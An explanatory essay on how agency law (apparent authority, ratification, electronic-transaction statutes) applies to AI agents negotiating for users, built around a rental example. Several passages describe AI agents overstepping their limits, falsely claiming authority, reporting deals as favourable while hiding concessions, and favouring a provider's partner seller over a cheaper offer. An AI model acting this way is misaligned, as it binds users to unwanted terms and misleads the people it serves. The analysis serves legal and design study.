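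The Court distinguished an earlier case, Florida v. Nixon, in which the client had neither approved nor protested when his lawyer explained a similar plan. That case seems to be weak support for letting Dana's agent go ahead if it asks about the dog and she doesn't reply, because a murder trial has to proceed on some strategy, while the agent can decline to sign.

Settlement is also final, and the client lives with the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Defendant’s Sixth Amendment Right to Autonomy in Maintaining Innocence* notes that the Supreme Court had earlier reasoned that a defendant should control his defense because he suffers if it fails. Likewise, Dana, not her agent, will spend twelve months in the apartment. But many of an AI agent's deals are easy to undo. If it buys a lamp that Dana can return within 30 days, finality gives her little reason to keep the decision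 for herself.

An AI agent's conflicts of interest differ from a lawyer's. Suppose a lawyer who takes a third of any settlement could raise the amount from $90,000 to $120,000 with 200 hours of extra work. The client would gain $20,000, but the lawyer would earn only $50 an hour and may prefer to settle now. An AI agent earns no fee and doesn't get tired, but its developer may have interests of its own. If the developer trains it to close as many deals as possible, the agent may concede too early for much the same reason as the lawyer.

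The last reason is that a lawyer knows the case better than the client's life. An AI agent with access to Dana's messages and bank account may know more about her than any lawyer would, which weakens the argument somewhat. An agent that knows its principal only from a short chat, like the book-trading agents in Anthropic's Project Swap, is in a worse position than a lawyer.

### Where the comparison fails

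Most clients rarely settle a lawsuit, so a lawyer can easily ask them each time. An AI agent may make hundreds of small deals for one person and can't ask about each. Even for lawsuits, *Compromise of Action by Counsel* suggests that a barrister could surely accept $9,999 on a $10,000 claim without asking. It makes more sense for an AI agent to ask only about decisions that are hard to reverse or that affect something the principal has said she cares about.

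A client bound by a settlement she had forbidden can also sue her lawyer, as in Fray v Voules, which makes it easier to accept a rule that protects the opponent. Dana can't sue her agent, and it is unclear what she could recover from the company that supplies it. If the landlord could hold her to whatever the agent signed, she might bear the whole loss, so she has reason to reserve more decisions for herself than she would with a solicitor.

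## Apparent authority and limits the other side cannot see

If Dana's agent signs at $1,900 with the dog without asking her, it has no actual authority, so whether the lease binds her depends on apparent authority.

Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent "or other actor" has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that it has authority to act for the principal, and "that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations". Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out that apparent authority depends on the third party's belief, whereas actual authority depends on the agent's. Dana's private instructions determine what her agent could reasonably believe about its authority, but they may not affect what the landlord could reasonably believe.

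### What the landlord must show

The landlord must actually have believed that the agent could agree. If he guessed that $1,900 was beyond its limit and hurried it into signing, he has no case.

The other side's belief that the agent has authority must also be reasonable. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2003), an economist's account of these rules, gives the example of a seller who lists a refrigerator at $400. A buyer's agent offers $700 for slightly faster delivery, and the seller knows the buyer would never value speed that highly, so the buyer does not have to pay. If the agent had offered $450, the buyer probably would have to pay, because the seller would have had little reason to suspect anything. Similarly, an offer of $1,900 in rent should not make a landlord suspicious if comparable apartments rent for about $1,850, but it should if they rent for $1,300.

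Finally, the belief must come from something Dana said or did. Rasmusen illustrates this with an employer who fires a sales agent and tells nobody. The agent then makes deals with three customers. One knew about his old job, another had seen a signed letter from the employer, and the third had only the agent's word. The first two can enforce their deals, but the third can't.

The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, adds that a principal may cause the belief without intending to. It also requires the other side to have relied on the belief to its detriment, which the text of section 2.03 does not. A landlord who had turned away another applicant could probably meet that requirement too.

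### Why an agent cannot vouch for itself

The leading English case on agents who claim too much authority is the House of Lords' *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas* (1986). Mundogas, a gas-trading company, was selling a ship, and the buyers would take it only if Mundogas chartered it back from them for three years. Its chartering manager, Magelssen, had authority to agree to the sale but not to the charter. The buyers knew that a manager in his position could not normally approve such a charter. But a shipbroker, who had offered Magelssen "a piece of the ship", assured the buyers that Magelssen had obtained special approval, and Magelssen signed the charter. After shipping rates fell, the buyers sued to enforce the charter, which Mundogas said it knew nothing about.

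They lost. Lord Keith explained that nothing Magelssen said about his own authority could help them. They needed a statement or conduct by the company's responsible management. His job title was not enough, because they knew the job did not carry this power. They also argued that they could not reasonably have been expected to check with Mundogas in the time available, but Lord Keith called that irrelevant.

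If an agent's own claim were enough to establish its authority, nobody could safely appoint an agent with limited powers, because the agent could remove any limit by denying it existed. This matters at least as much for an AI agent, since a language model can write "I have full authority to agree" whether or not it is true.

### "My principal has agreed"

The Court of Appeal reached a seemingly opposite result in First Energy v Hungarian International Bank (1993). As Leow recounts in *Attribution and Agency*, First Energy wanted a loan and knew that Jamison, a senior manager at the bank's Manchester branch, could not approve it himself. He sent a signed letter indicating that the bank had approved the loan internally, which it had not. The court held the bank to the deal.

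Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that any other result would defeat the parties' reasonable expectations and ignore how banks and their business customers negotiate in practice (Magrath, *Law Report*, 1993). Lord Justice Evans did not think the authority to communicate a decision had to match the authority to make it (quoted in IndiaCorpLaw, *Ostensible Authority and Estoppel*, 2012).

Leow identifies an awkward consequence of this: the principal is not bound if an agent without authority says "I approved the deal", but may have to perform the deal if the agent says "I got approval for the deal". The judges in *Armagas* thought such a distinction defied common sense.

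The cases are easier to reconcile if we ask whom the principal has put in charge of reporting its decisions. A bank normally has its branch managers tell business customers what head office has decided. Mundogas had done nothing to make the buyers expect Magelssen to report special approvals.

The Privy Council's *Kelly v Fraser* (2012) fits this reading. Fraser, the chief executive of a Jamaican insurance company, moved about J$14.7 million of pension savings into the company's plan. Only the plan's trustees could approve the transfer, and they never knew about it. But they had left the daily running of the plan to the company's benefits division, whose head wrote to Fraser confirming that his money had arrived. When the plan closed, the trustees ignored the transfer in dividing the surplus and gave him about J$870,000 instead of J$6.8 million. The trial judge found that the division's usual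 authority included telling him that the trustees had accepted the transfer, and Fraser eventually won. Lee Pey Woan's *The Apparent Authority of the Unauthorised Agent* (2014) treats the decision as an unequivocal endorsement of *First Energy*, a decision some had doubted.

Suppose the landlord knows that Dana's agent needs her approval above $1,800, and it writes to him, "Dana has approved $1,900." She had only said that the apartment sounded nice. Under *Armagas*, the agent's message alone does not bind her. But if she had told the landlord "my assistant will let you know what I decide", she would have made the agent her messenger, and he could rely on its message under *First Energy*.

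Dana could also cause this problem while trying to protect herself. Keith described a rare exception in which the principal assures the counterparty that the agent will sign only with her approval. If the agent then signs without it, the principal may be unable to deny that she approved. So it is dangerous for Dana to write, "Don't worry, it won't sign anything I haven't okayed." She would do better to tell the landlord that any approval will come from her own phone number.

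Lawyers also disagree about what the landlord could recover. Sarah Worthington, whose argument Leow sets out, thinks someone misled by a false report of approval should often be compensated only for the losses he suffered by relying on it. An English judge agreed in Stavrinides v Bank of Cyprus (2019). Leow replies that apparent authority works by barring the principal from denying what the agent said. If the agent said the principal had approved the deal, the court must proceed as if she had, and the deal binds her in full.

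The difference could be large. A year's rent at $1,900 a month comes to $22,800, while a landlord who needs two weeks to find another tenant loses about $900. Worthington's result seems fairer to Dana, but Leow's fits better with how English courts usually explain apparent authority.

### Who could have avoided the mistake more cheaply?

Rasmusen argues that these rules mostly put the loss on whoever could have prevented the mistake at the lowest cost. That is usually the principal, who chooses and instructs the agent, can check its work, and can tell others about its limits.

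In Butler v. Maples, a buyer told his agent in 1863 to pay an average of 30 cents a pound for cotton. The agent bought 144 bales at 40 cents, and 90 of them burned before anyone could load them onto a boat. The U.S. Supreme Court made the buyer pay. The seller had no practical way to discover the secret price limit, and the buyer could have disclosed it.

The seller bears the loss when he could easily have checked the agent's authority. Suppose a principal tells a farmer that his agent may buy sheep once the price of wool abroad reaches a certain level. If the agent falsely says that it has, and the farmer sells without looking up the price, the principal does not have to pay.

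Rasmusen's model expresses the total gain from a deal roughly as

gain = (V_p − V_t) − f(c_p, c_t) × X − c_a − (c_p + c_t)

V_p is the value of the right purchase to the principal, and V_t is the other side's cost of providing it. The function f gives the probability that the agent buys the wrong thing, and X is the resulting loss. The cost of using the agent is c_a, while c_p and c_t are what the principal and the other side spend on care. More care by either of them makes a mistake less likely, with diminishing returns.

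For the no-dog lease, suppose keeping the dog is worth $2,400 a year to Dana and allowing it would cost the landlord $400, so X is $2,000. If a text from the landlord to Dana would cut the chance of a mistaken lease from 10% to 2%, it would save 0.08 × $2,000, or $160 on average. Almost any text is worth sending for that saving, and so is a sentence from Dana telling the landlord about the dog at the start.

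That points to the argument's main weakness, which Rasmusen acknowledges. Both sides can take useful care, but courts usually either enforce a contract or refuse to. If Dana always bears the loss, the landlord has no reason to send the text, and if he always bears it, she has no reason to mention the dog. The legal scholar Michael Whincop has proposed splitting the loss when both sides should have been careful. Rasmusen objects that a split gives each of them some incentive to be careful, but not enough.

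Liability also discourages people from using agents. If Dana had to pay for every mistake, however unforeseeable, she might negotiate for herself even where an agent would save both sides trouble. George Cohen explains the law differently, arguing that courts mainly try to stop two of the three parties from colluding against the third. Rasmusen replies that collusion is a special case of his own principle, since whoever colludes can prevent the harm by not colluding. His principle also covers honest mistakes, which are probably the more common problem with AI agents.

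The argument was also made for employers and their staff. Dana can instruct her agent, but she cannot retrain it, and threatening to fire it would not improve its behavior. Its developer may be able to prevent some mistakes more easily than Dana or the landlord, but Rasmusen's model does not include a developer. Still, Dana is usually better placed than the landlord to bear the risk of an undisclosed limit, because she knows the limit exists and he would have to suspect it before he could ask.

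### Dana's private limit

Suppose Dana gives the agent access to her email and tells the landlord that her assistant will handle the lease, but privately tells the agent to ask her before agreeing to rent above $1,800. If the agent agrees to $1,900, and that is an ordinary rent for the area, the landlord has a good argument that the lease binds Dana. Her position closely resembles the cotton buyer's.

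Dana may be no better off if the agent writes under her name and the landlord thinks he is dealing with her. In Watteau v. Fenwick (1892), brewers owned a beer-house but left the manager's name over the door. They had forbidden him to buy anything for it except bottled ales and mineral waters. He ordered cigars and Bovril from a supplier who took him for the owner, and the court made the brewers pay. Apparent authority does not quite explain the result, because the supplier did not think he was dealing with an agent. American lawyers called the agent's power in such cases inherent agency power, a label the Third Restatement dropped. A court would probably still be reluctant to let Dana rely on a limit she had hidden by having the agent write under her name.

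She can also become liable by staying silent. Open Casebook describes a related rule, estoppel, that makes a principal liable if she knows that someone wrongly believes the agent can bind her and takes no reasonable steps to correct him. In a case that Rasmusen cites, a club's secretary ordered supplies for a restaurant company without the club's permission. The club regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them, so it could not deny that the secretary was acting for it. If Dana's app shows her every message and she reads that the landlord considers $1,900 settled, she should write to him at once.

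### What the landlord knows

The landlord's situation changes only slightly if he knows he is dealing with an AI. (Whether agency law applies to AI systems at all is a separate question.) He cannot infer the $1,800 limit from that fact. But apparent authority often rests on a position that people generally associate with certain powers, such as sales manager, and AI assistants have no such settled position. Some can sign contracts and others only pass on messages, so he needs some further sign from Dana that her assistant may agree to a lease.

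The landlord should also notice when the agent is plainly malfunctioning. Rasmusen argues that a seller who knows an agent is drunk should not be able to enforce the agent's order. If the landlord offers $1,750 with the dog and the agent counters with $1,900, he should ask Dana what is going on.

Telling the landlord the limit has a much stronger effect. The House of Lords held that general apparent authority can never arise where the counterparty knows that the agent's authority excludes that kind of deal. It should not matter whether the landlord learned of the limit from Dana or from the agent. An agent cannot create its own authority by claiming to have it, but once it has truthfully said "I need her approval above $1,800", the landlord can no longer reasonably believe that it can sign at $1,900 alone. This protects Dana but weakens her bargaining position, because the landlord now has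 a figure to aim for.

Limits that apply to several purchases together are less reliable. In Mussey v. Beecher (1849), an agent who was authorized to buy up to $2,000 of books falsely told a bookseller that he had not yet reached the limit. The principal won. But in an example from the older Restatement, a principal tells a farmer that his agent may come to buy one sheep. The agent has already bought one elsewhere when he buys from the farmer, and the principal must pay for the second sheep. The two results are hard to reconcile. Dana's rent limit avoids this problem because the landlord can compare it with the proposed rent.

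The agent's first message might include a machine-readable statement of the limit. If the landlord's software reads the statement and shows it to him, he knows the limit as surely as if Dana had called him. If neither he nor his software ever opens that part of the message, the statement probably does little for her. In Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill (1947), the Supreme Court held a farmer to limits on a government insurer's authority, but only under a rule that protects the government, and Dana has no such protection. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register, where the limits appeared. Dana's case would improve if landlords' software routinely read these statements, because checking would then take almost no effort and a landlord who skipped it would look careless.

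Such a statement can also create authority that Dana no longer wants the agent to have. Suppose it gives the limit as $1,800, and she then privately lowers the limit to $1,700. If the agent signs at $1,780, the landlord still has Dana's statement that the agent may agree to that amount, so he is in the same position as the customer who had seen the fired salesman's letter. The statement should therefore expire quickly or let the landlord's software check that it is still current.

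### What a private limit can and cannot do

A limit in the agent's instructions determines what the agent may do. With a human agent, it also gives the principal grounds to punish disobedience, which Rasmusen considers the chief use of hidden instructions. Dana cannot usefully punish software, so her private limit protects her only as far as the agent obeys it. Every model in Liu's tests sometimes failed to obey such limits.

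Even the hard limit may not protect Dana against a landlord who is reasonably unaware of it. If the agent signs at $2,000 and that is a plausible rent, she could owe $600 more over the year than under the worst terms she would have accepted.

She can protect herself without revealing either number by telling the landlord at the start that there is no lease until she signs it herself. But then the agent could not close even at $1,780 while she is asleep. If she wants it to be able to close without her, she has to tell the landlord where its authority stops or accept some risk that he will hold her to a higher rent.

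## Ratifying a deal after the fact

Suppose Dana's agent signs a lease at $1,900 that allows the dog, without asking her, and she likes the lease. She can adopt it by ratification, which section 4.01 of the Restatement defines as affirming an earlier act done by someone else. The act then has the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. Ratification is retroactive under section 4.02, so if the agent signed on Friday and Dana approves on Sunday, the lease has been binding since Friday.

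Dana may need to ratify the lease even when the landlord could already hold her to it. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that under English law a principal can't rely on apparent authority, so if the landlord changes his mind, Dana can't hold him to the lease unless she ratifies it. The American Restatements would also let her rely on apparent authority, but DeMott, who was Reporter for the third one, notes that very few reported cases apply that rule.

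DeMott treats the details of ratification as a compromise between two requirements: the principal must really have consented, and a decision made after the event must not unfairly harm the counterparty.

### What Dana must know

Consent depends on knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. Under Section 4.06, which is slightly narrower, Dana is not bound if she approved without knowing the material facts and did not realize she was missing any.

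If the agent writes "I got the apartment for $1,750!" and leaves out that the dog has to go, her delighted reply does not ratify the lease. But if the message mentions "some conditions, see attached" and she approves without opening the attachment, she has probably accepted the risk of what it says. By contrast, the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a company had not ratified its agent's breaches of a federal telemarketing law, because it didn't know of them and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

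The rule is less helpful about deals the agent failed to get. Suppose the agent accurately reports a $1,750 lease that excludes the dog, but doesn't mention that the landlord had hinted he would accept the dog for $1,850. Dana knows every term of the lease she is approving, and the possibility of a better lease is arguably not a fact about this one. Her approval may well bind her to the landlord, even though she has good reason to be angry with the agent.

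### Silence and kept benefits

Dana can also ratify a deal through her conduct. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction with notes, quotes a 1972 decision, Rakestraw v. Rodrigues, under which a court may infer that a principal adopted a deal from conduct that makes sense only if she meant to approve it. If Dana knows the terms of the $1,900 lease, collects the keys and moves in, she has ratified it.

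Silence alone is weaker evidence. A Texas court, in *Panamerican Operating, Inc., a Texas Corporation v. Maud Smith Estate*, quoted the Restatement's general test, under which silence can count as affirmance if a reasonable person would have spoken up to prevent others from drawing that inference. One quiet weekend after Dana learns of the lease probably doesn't meet it. But if the agent had rented a parking space from the same landlord several times, and she had let an over-limit price stand each time, he could reasonably take her silence as a yes. (Such a history may also widen what the agent can do next time.)

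Someone can enter a contract by saying nothing, which seems at odds with the ordinary rule that a contract requires a show of assent. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, studied 15 Supreme Court cases to find out how the two fit together. He concludes that ratification is part of agency law, in which principals can owe duties they never personally agreed to. According to DeMott, South African courts are more cautious and find ratification only when the principal's conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

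Keeping money does not always ratify a deal either. In Siener v. Zeff (2008), a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer on the other side argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking that money. The Colorado court would not accept this without further fact-finding, because nothing the client had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the deal.

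If Dana discovers the no-pets clause two weeks after moving in, the move did not ratify it. If she then stays for months without objecting, she would struggle to claim that she never agreed.

### All of the lease or none of it

Under section 4.07, Dana can ratify the transaction only as a whole. She can't accept the rent of $1,750 and reject the clause that excludes her dog, because the landlord never agreed to that combination. She can propose it to the landlord as a new deal.

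Ratifying also makes her answerable for how the agent got the lease. If it told the landlord that she earns $120,000 when she earns $80,000, and she ratifies the lease, he can bring claims against her over the false statement, even if she never asked the agent to lie. DeMott points out that without this rule, a principal could keep the gains from an agent's misrepresentation and reject the blame.

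### How long the landlord must wait

Ratification lets Dana see what happens to rents before she commits to the $1,900 lease, without paying for the extra time. If she finds a similar apartment for $1,800 over the weekend, she can reject the lease, and if rents jump, she can ratify it. Meanwhile, the landlord may have turned away other applicants.

English law gave the principal most of the advantage in Bolton Partners v Lambert (1889). Lambert offered to buy a company's property, and an agent without authority accepted on the company's behalf. Lambert withdrew his offer before the company ratified the acceptance. The Court of Appeal still held him to the contract, because the ratification took effect from the moment of acceptance and his withdrawal was therefore too late.

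American law gives the landlord more protection. Under section 4.05, ratification fails if the landlord has already shown that he wants to withdraw, apparently even if he knew from the start that the agent lacked authority. It also fails if circumstances have changed so much that binding him would be unfair. For example, if an agent sells a house without authority and it burns down, the owner cannot then ratify the sale and make the buyer pay.

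German law has a tidier solution: the landlord can demand an answer, and if Dana doesn't give one within two weeks, she is treated as having refused. One set of European contract principles first treated silence after such a demand as ratification, but that rule was later reversed. English courts allow a reasonable time, which depends on the circumstances. For an apartment that other people want to view on Monday, that can hardly be more than a day or two.

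### An agent that hides its principal

The English House of Lords added another limit in Keighley, Maxsted v Durant (1901), holding that a firm could not ratify a purchase made by someone who had not claimed to act for anyone else. Roberts, a corn merchant, had authority to buy wheat jointly for himself and the firm of Keighley, Maxsted, up to a certain price. He bought from Durant above that price and in his own name, although he privately meant the wheat for both himself and the firm. The firm agreed to take the wheat but then refused delivery, and Durant could not make it pay.

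The Third Restatement rejects this result and lets an undisclosed principal ratify, on the view that she should be free to make that choice. It still requires that the person who acted was her agent or claimed to be. As an easy precaution, Dana's agent should say in its first message that it is acting for her.

### Agreeing now and confirming later

A developer could try having the agent routinely close any deal that looked good and ask Dana to ratify it afterwards. How well this works depends heavily on what the agent writes to the landlord.

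If the agent simply accepts a lease in the ask-first band, Dana may have nothing left to confirm. If the landlord reasonably believes that the agent has authority, apparent authority may bind her to the lease even if she doesn't want it. Otherwise, she can refuse it, but under American law the landlord can also withdraw until she ratifies, so she could lose a lease she wants.

The agent could instead accept on the condition that Dana confirms by noon tomorrow, much as a diplomat signs ad referendum. This protects her but rarely binds the landlord. In ordinary contract law, an acceptance that adds a condition may count as a counteroffer, which would end his original offer. In Watson v Davies (1931), an English court also declined to apply the Bolton rule to an acceptance that was openly subject to approval, so the other side could withdraw. The agent would do better to leave the landlord's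 offer as it stands, tell him that it is taking the offer to Dana, and ask him to keep it open. His promise to do so is usually enforceable only if he gets something in return, so a $50 holding fee might be worth paying.

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration that builds this arrangement into software. The buyer's agents submit a fixed mandate with a secret spending ceiling, and the sellers submit sealed bids. A program with fixed rules sets the price halfway between the seller's lowest price and either the buyer's ceiling or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. If the seller's lowest price is $910 and the upper limit is the buyer's ceiling of $1,000, the price is $955. The program then presents binding offers, and no money moves until the consumer approves one. Sellers have to join the system, which Dana's landlord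 has not done. The formula also divides only money, so it would protect the dog only if Dana had included the dog in the mandate.

A third option is for the agent to accept on terms that let Dana cancel within, say, 48 hours. This binds the landlord at once, though he will probably want something in return. Dana would have to authorize it in advance ("you may sign above $1,800 if I can cancel"), because her current instruction is to ask first, and a right to cancel doesn't satisfy that instruction.

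The conditional and cancellable versions differ most when Dana fails to answer. Let q be the probability that she would want the lease, G her gain if she gets a lease she wants, and L her loss if she is stuck with one she doesn't. If she never sees the message, the conditional acceptance lapses and costs her q × G on average, while the cancellable one stands and costs her (1 − q) × L. The cancellable version is better in that event only if

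q > L ÷ (G + L)

At $1,900 with the dog, G might be $600, her savings over the year compared with her hard limit. If an unwanted lease would cost her $1,200, the agent should be more than two-thirds sure she would say yes. If the lease excludes the dog and the loss is $2,400, the agent should be more than 80% sure, and it has little basis for that much confidence about the dog.

### Whether later approval can replace asking

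There is a reasonable case for asking Dana afterwards. She would judge a real lease rather than a hypothetical one, the apartment would not go to someone else while she slept, and she would spend no time on negotiations that failed. If she could refuse without consequence and could see everything that mattered, she would seem to lose nothing.

Both conditions often fail. Once the agent has signed, it stops looking, and the other apartments on its list go to other people. The landlord has also learned that $1,900 seemed acceptable to Dana's side, so Dana can't easily reject the lease and resume bargaining for $1,800. The agent may also have paid a deposit that Dana would lose by refusing.

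A principal may approve a deal after the fact only because refusing it would be worse. The law makes some allowance for this. Ratification normally ends the principal's claims against the agent, but not if she ratified to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's example, an agent lends his principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy without releasing the agent. A developer who counted every such approval as a sign of satisfaction would wrongly include users who approved only to avoid a loss.

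The other condition, that Dana can see what she gave up, is harder to meet. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Project Deal, an office marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got a budget of $100. Their agents then posted goods and haggled in Slack for a week without going back to them for approval or guidance. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

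Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which no goods were exchanged. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are not trivial, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

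The participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant that a deal favored neither side, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could produce. They ranked the results after seeing what they had bought and sold in all four markets. Dana would have less to compare if her agent showed her one signed lease.

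Project Deal did not test ratification, because the participants had agreed to the arrangement beforehand and nobody asked them to approve or reject a deal. The sums were also small, and a sample of 28 could easily be too small to reveal a real preference. Dana would surely notice $200 a month. But the seller of the bike could not tell from a $38 sale that $65 had been possible, and seeing the price on a confirmation screen would not have helped.

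Some mistakes were easier to see, such as when one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He would have caught this if the agent had asked him before or after the purchase. Anthropic was pleased with the experiment, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. But where it described the agents acting without consulting their owners, Anthropic added in a footnote that "this doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world".

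Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news article, reports that 201 employees took part in Project Swap, the book-trading sequel. Half of the agents were to be ruthless, and the other half were also to see that everyone went home with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, and so gave up some of what their own people wanted for the sake of others. On average, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than the second group, whereas agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those on Haiku.

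But the scores used Claude's estimate of each person's tastes, which was wrong on nearly four in ten pairs. An agent that reports on its own deal also relies on its own estimate of what its principal wants. If it wrongly believes that Dana cares more about rent than about the dog, it will concede on the dog to get a better rent and then tell her the deal went well. She can correct it only if it tells her plainly what it gave up.

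Dana also has to read the agent's report. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic is an extreme case, and a notice about a lease is much shorter than an agent's full output. Dana will read a notice about her apartment, but she may not read one about the fortieth small purchase of the month. If she keeps the goods, she may find it hard to argue that she never approved the purchase.

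If the agent discovers it has signed without authority, it should tell Dana at once, before she moves in or the landlord turns anyone else away. The message should give the full terms, what the agent conceded, any better offer it knew of, and what she would lose by refusing. Until she answers, the agent should not tell the landlord that she has approved.

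## Whether agency law applies to an AI system

The rules on authority and ratification developed around human agents, and American law does not count Dana's software as an agent. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, an agent must be a "person", which includes companies and governments but not programs, because they cannot hold rights or owe duties. The official comment treats computer programs, for now, as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

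DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares such a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm an employee caused on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott sees no similar defense for someone whose software malfunctioned.

Treating the agent as a tool can be harder on Dana than agency law would be. Suppose her agent finds the listing by itself, she never contacts the landlord, and the agent accepts $1,900 with the dog. If the agent were human, the landlord would have only the agent's word that it had authority, and the lease probably wouldn't bind Dana. If the agent is a tool, its acceptance is Dana's own message, so its authority doesn't matter.

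DeMott describes a case in which a man used an email address at another company's domain to order scrap railcars, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The court held that the company did not have to pay, because a company email address does not show what its holder is authorized to agree to. Under the tool view, the company would probably have had to pay if its own purchasing software had sent the order.

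There are good reasons for the tool view. Dana chose to use the software, the landlord can't inspect it, and she shouldn't be able to keep its good deals and disown the bad ones. But unlike a fax machine, which sends what its owner puts into it, Dana's agent may decide for itself how much keeping the dog matters to her. DeMott was writing around 2006 about programs that act within limits set by their programming. If Dana's agent agrees to a no-dog lease, it is hard to call that her own act in the same sense.

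An article in Communications of the ACM argues the opposite, that the law should recognize sufficiently sophisticated programs as the legal agents of their users. The proposal's main aim is to protect people who use or deal with such programs by giving them a well-developed body of law to rely on. Dana would regain the defense that her agent lacked authority. But much of agency law depends on the agent being able to pay damages, and recognition alone would not give the program any money.

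### Borrowing from agency law

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject applying agency law directly to AI agents because software neither consents to the relationship nor fears a penalty. They add that negative feedback during training should not be mistaken for pain. They instead use agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them.

For example, the law relies on fear of liability to make human agents disclose whom they represent. Desai and Riedl note that software usually reaches a seller through an API, an interface with fixed rules about what a program may request. The seller can build its API to require an agent to state whom it represents and the extent of its authority. This seems promising for buying a book from a large store, but it does little for Dana if her landlord negotiates by email. An automatic check on the $1,800 threshold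 would also approve the $1,750 offer that excludes the dog.

Riedl and Desai also think that developers have neglected loyalty. In an example from their earlier paper, a buyer wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed within the buyer's limit, and the buyer may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

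Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses agency law to identify problems, but is less hopeful about the usual remedies. Principals control human agents by rewarding them for good results, monitoring them and suing them. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl reply that credit cards, insurance and APIs already give online commerce much of what it needs. Their reply is less convincing for a lease, because Dana can't return it.

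*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, argues that comparing AI systems to legal agents will mislead users into thinking that the systems owe them loyalty. A human agent may serve several principals only if they all consent. An AI agent follows rules from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that built the product and the user, and the developer's instructions can override the user's. Removing the other parties' rules would not be an improvement, since a system loyal only to its user might break the law on request.

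This argument seems too broad, because it would also apply to a human broker, who must obey the law and her firm's rules but can still be loyal to her client about the rent. A developer's rule against forging pay slips takes away nothing Dana is entitled to. A developer's commission from a listing site, however, is a real conflict of interest, and agency law describes it rather well.

The submission is more persuasive about who the agent is. It rejects the idea that the AI system could be a subagent working under its provider, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. It concludes that the only plausible agent is the provider, which would take full responsibility for what its software does. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, similarly warn companies that a court might find them to be their customers' agents. The court would look at how the customer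 set up the software and the terms she accepted. Some providers' terms already declare an agency relationship.

### What the statutes provide

Statutes have settled part of the question without deciding whether software can be an agent. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under Minnesota's version of section 14 of the Act (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*), two programs may form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms, and a program and an individual may also form one. Other law determines the contract's terms.

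So Dana can't escape a lease merely because she never read it. Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic message to a person if it was her act, and the official comment extends this to an order her computer issues by itself. The Act calls a program that does this an "electronic agent", but the comments make clear that it is a machine and its user's tool.

Section 10's rule on errors protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. Suppose the landlord means to ask for $1,870 but types $1,780, and Dana's agent accepts at once. He can undo the deal if he reports the mistake promptly and has not benefited from it. If the agent had first asked him to confirm the figure, he would lose this protection. The rule does not protect Dana when her own software makes the mistake, so she would have to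 rely on ordinary contract law.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade-law commission, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and a surprising outcome does not by itself change this.

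According to the official guide, this means the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the lease, that is almost certainly Dana. The guide also distinguishes attribution from liability and leaves the law of agency in place. Article 7 therefore establishes whose message the acceptance was, but its legal consequences depend on other law.

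### Unexpected actions

Article 8, which countries may leave out, lets users disown a result in limited cases. The other side may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it *and* the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, in discussions of the draft, an unexpected action meant one that leads to a contract the user would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms.

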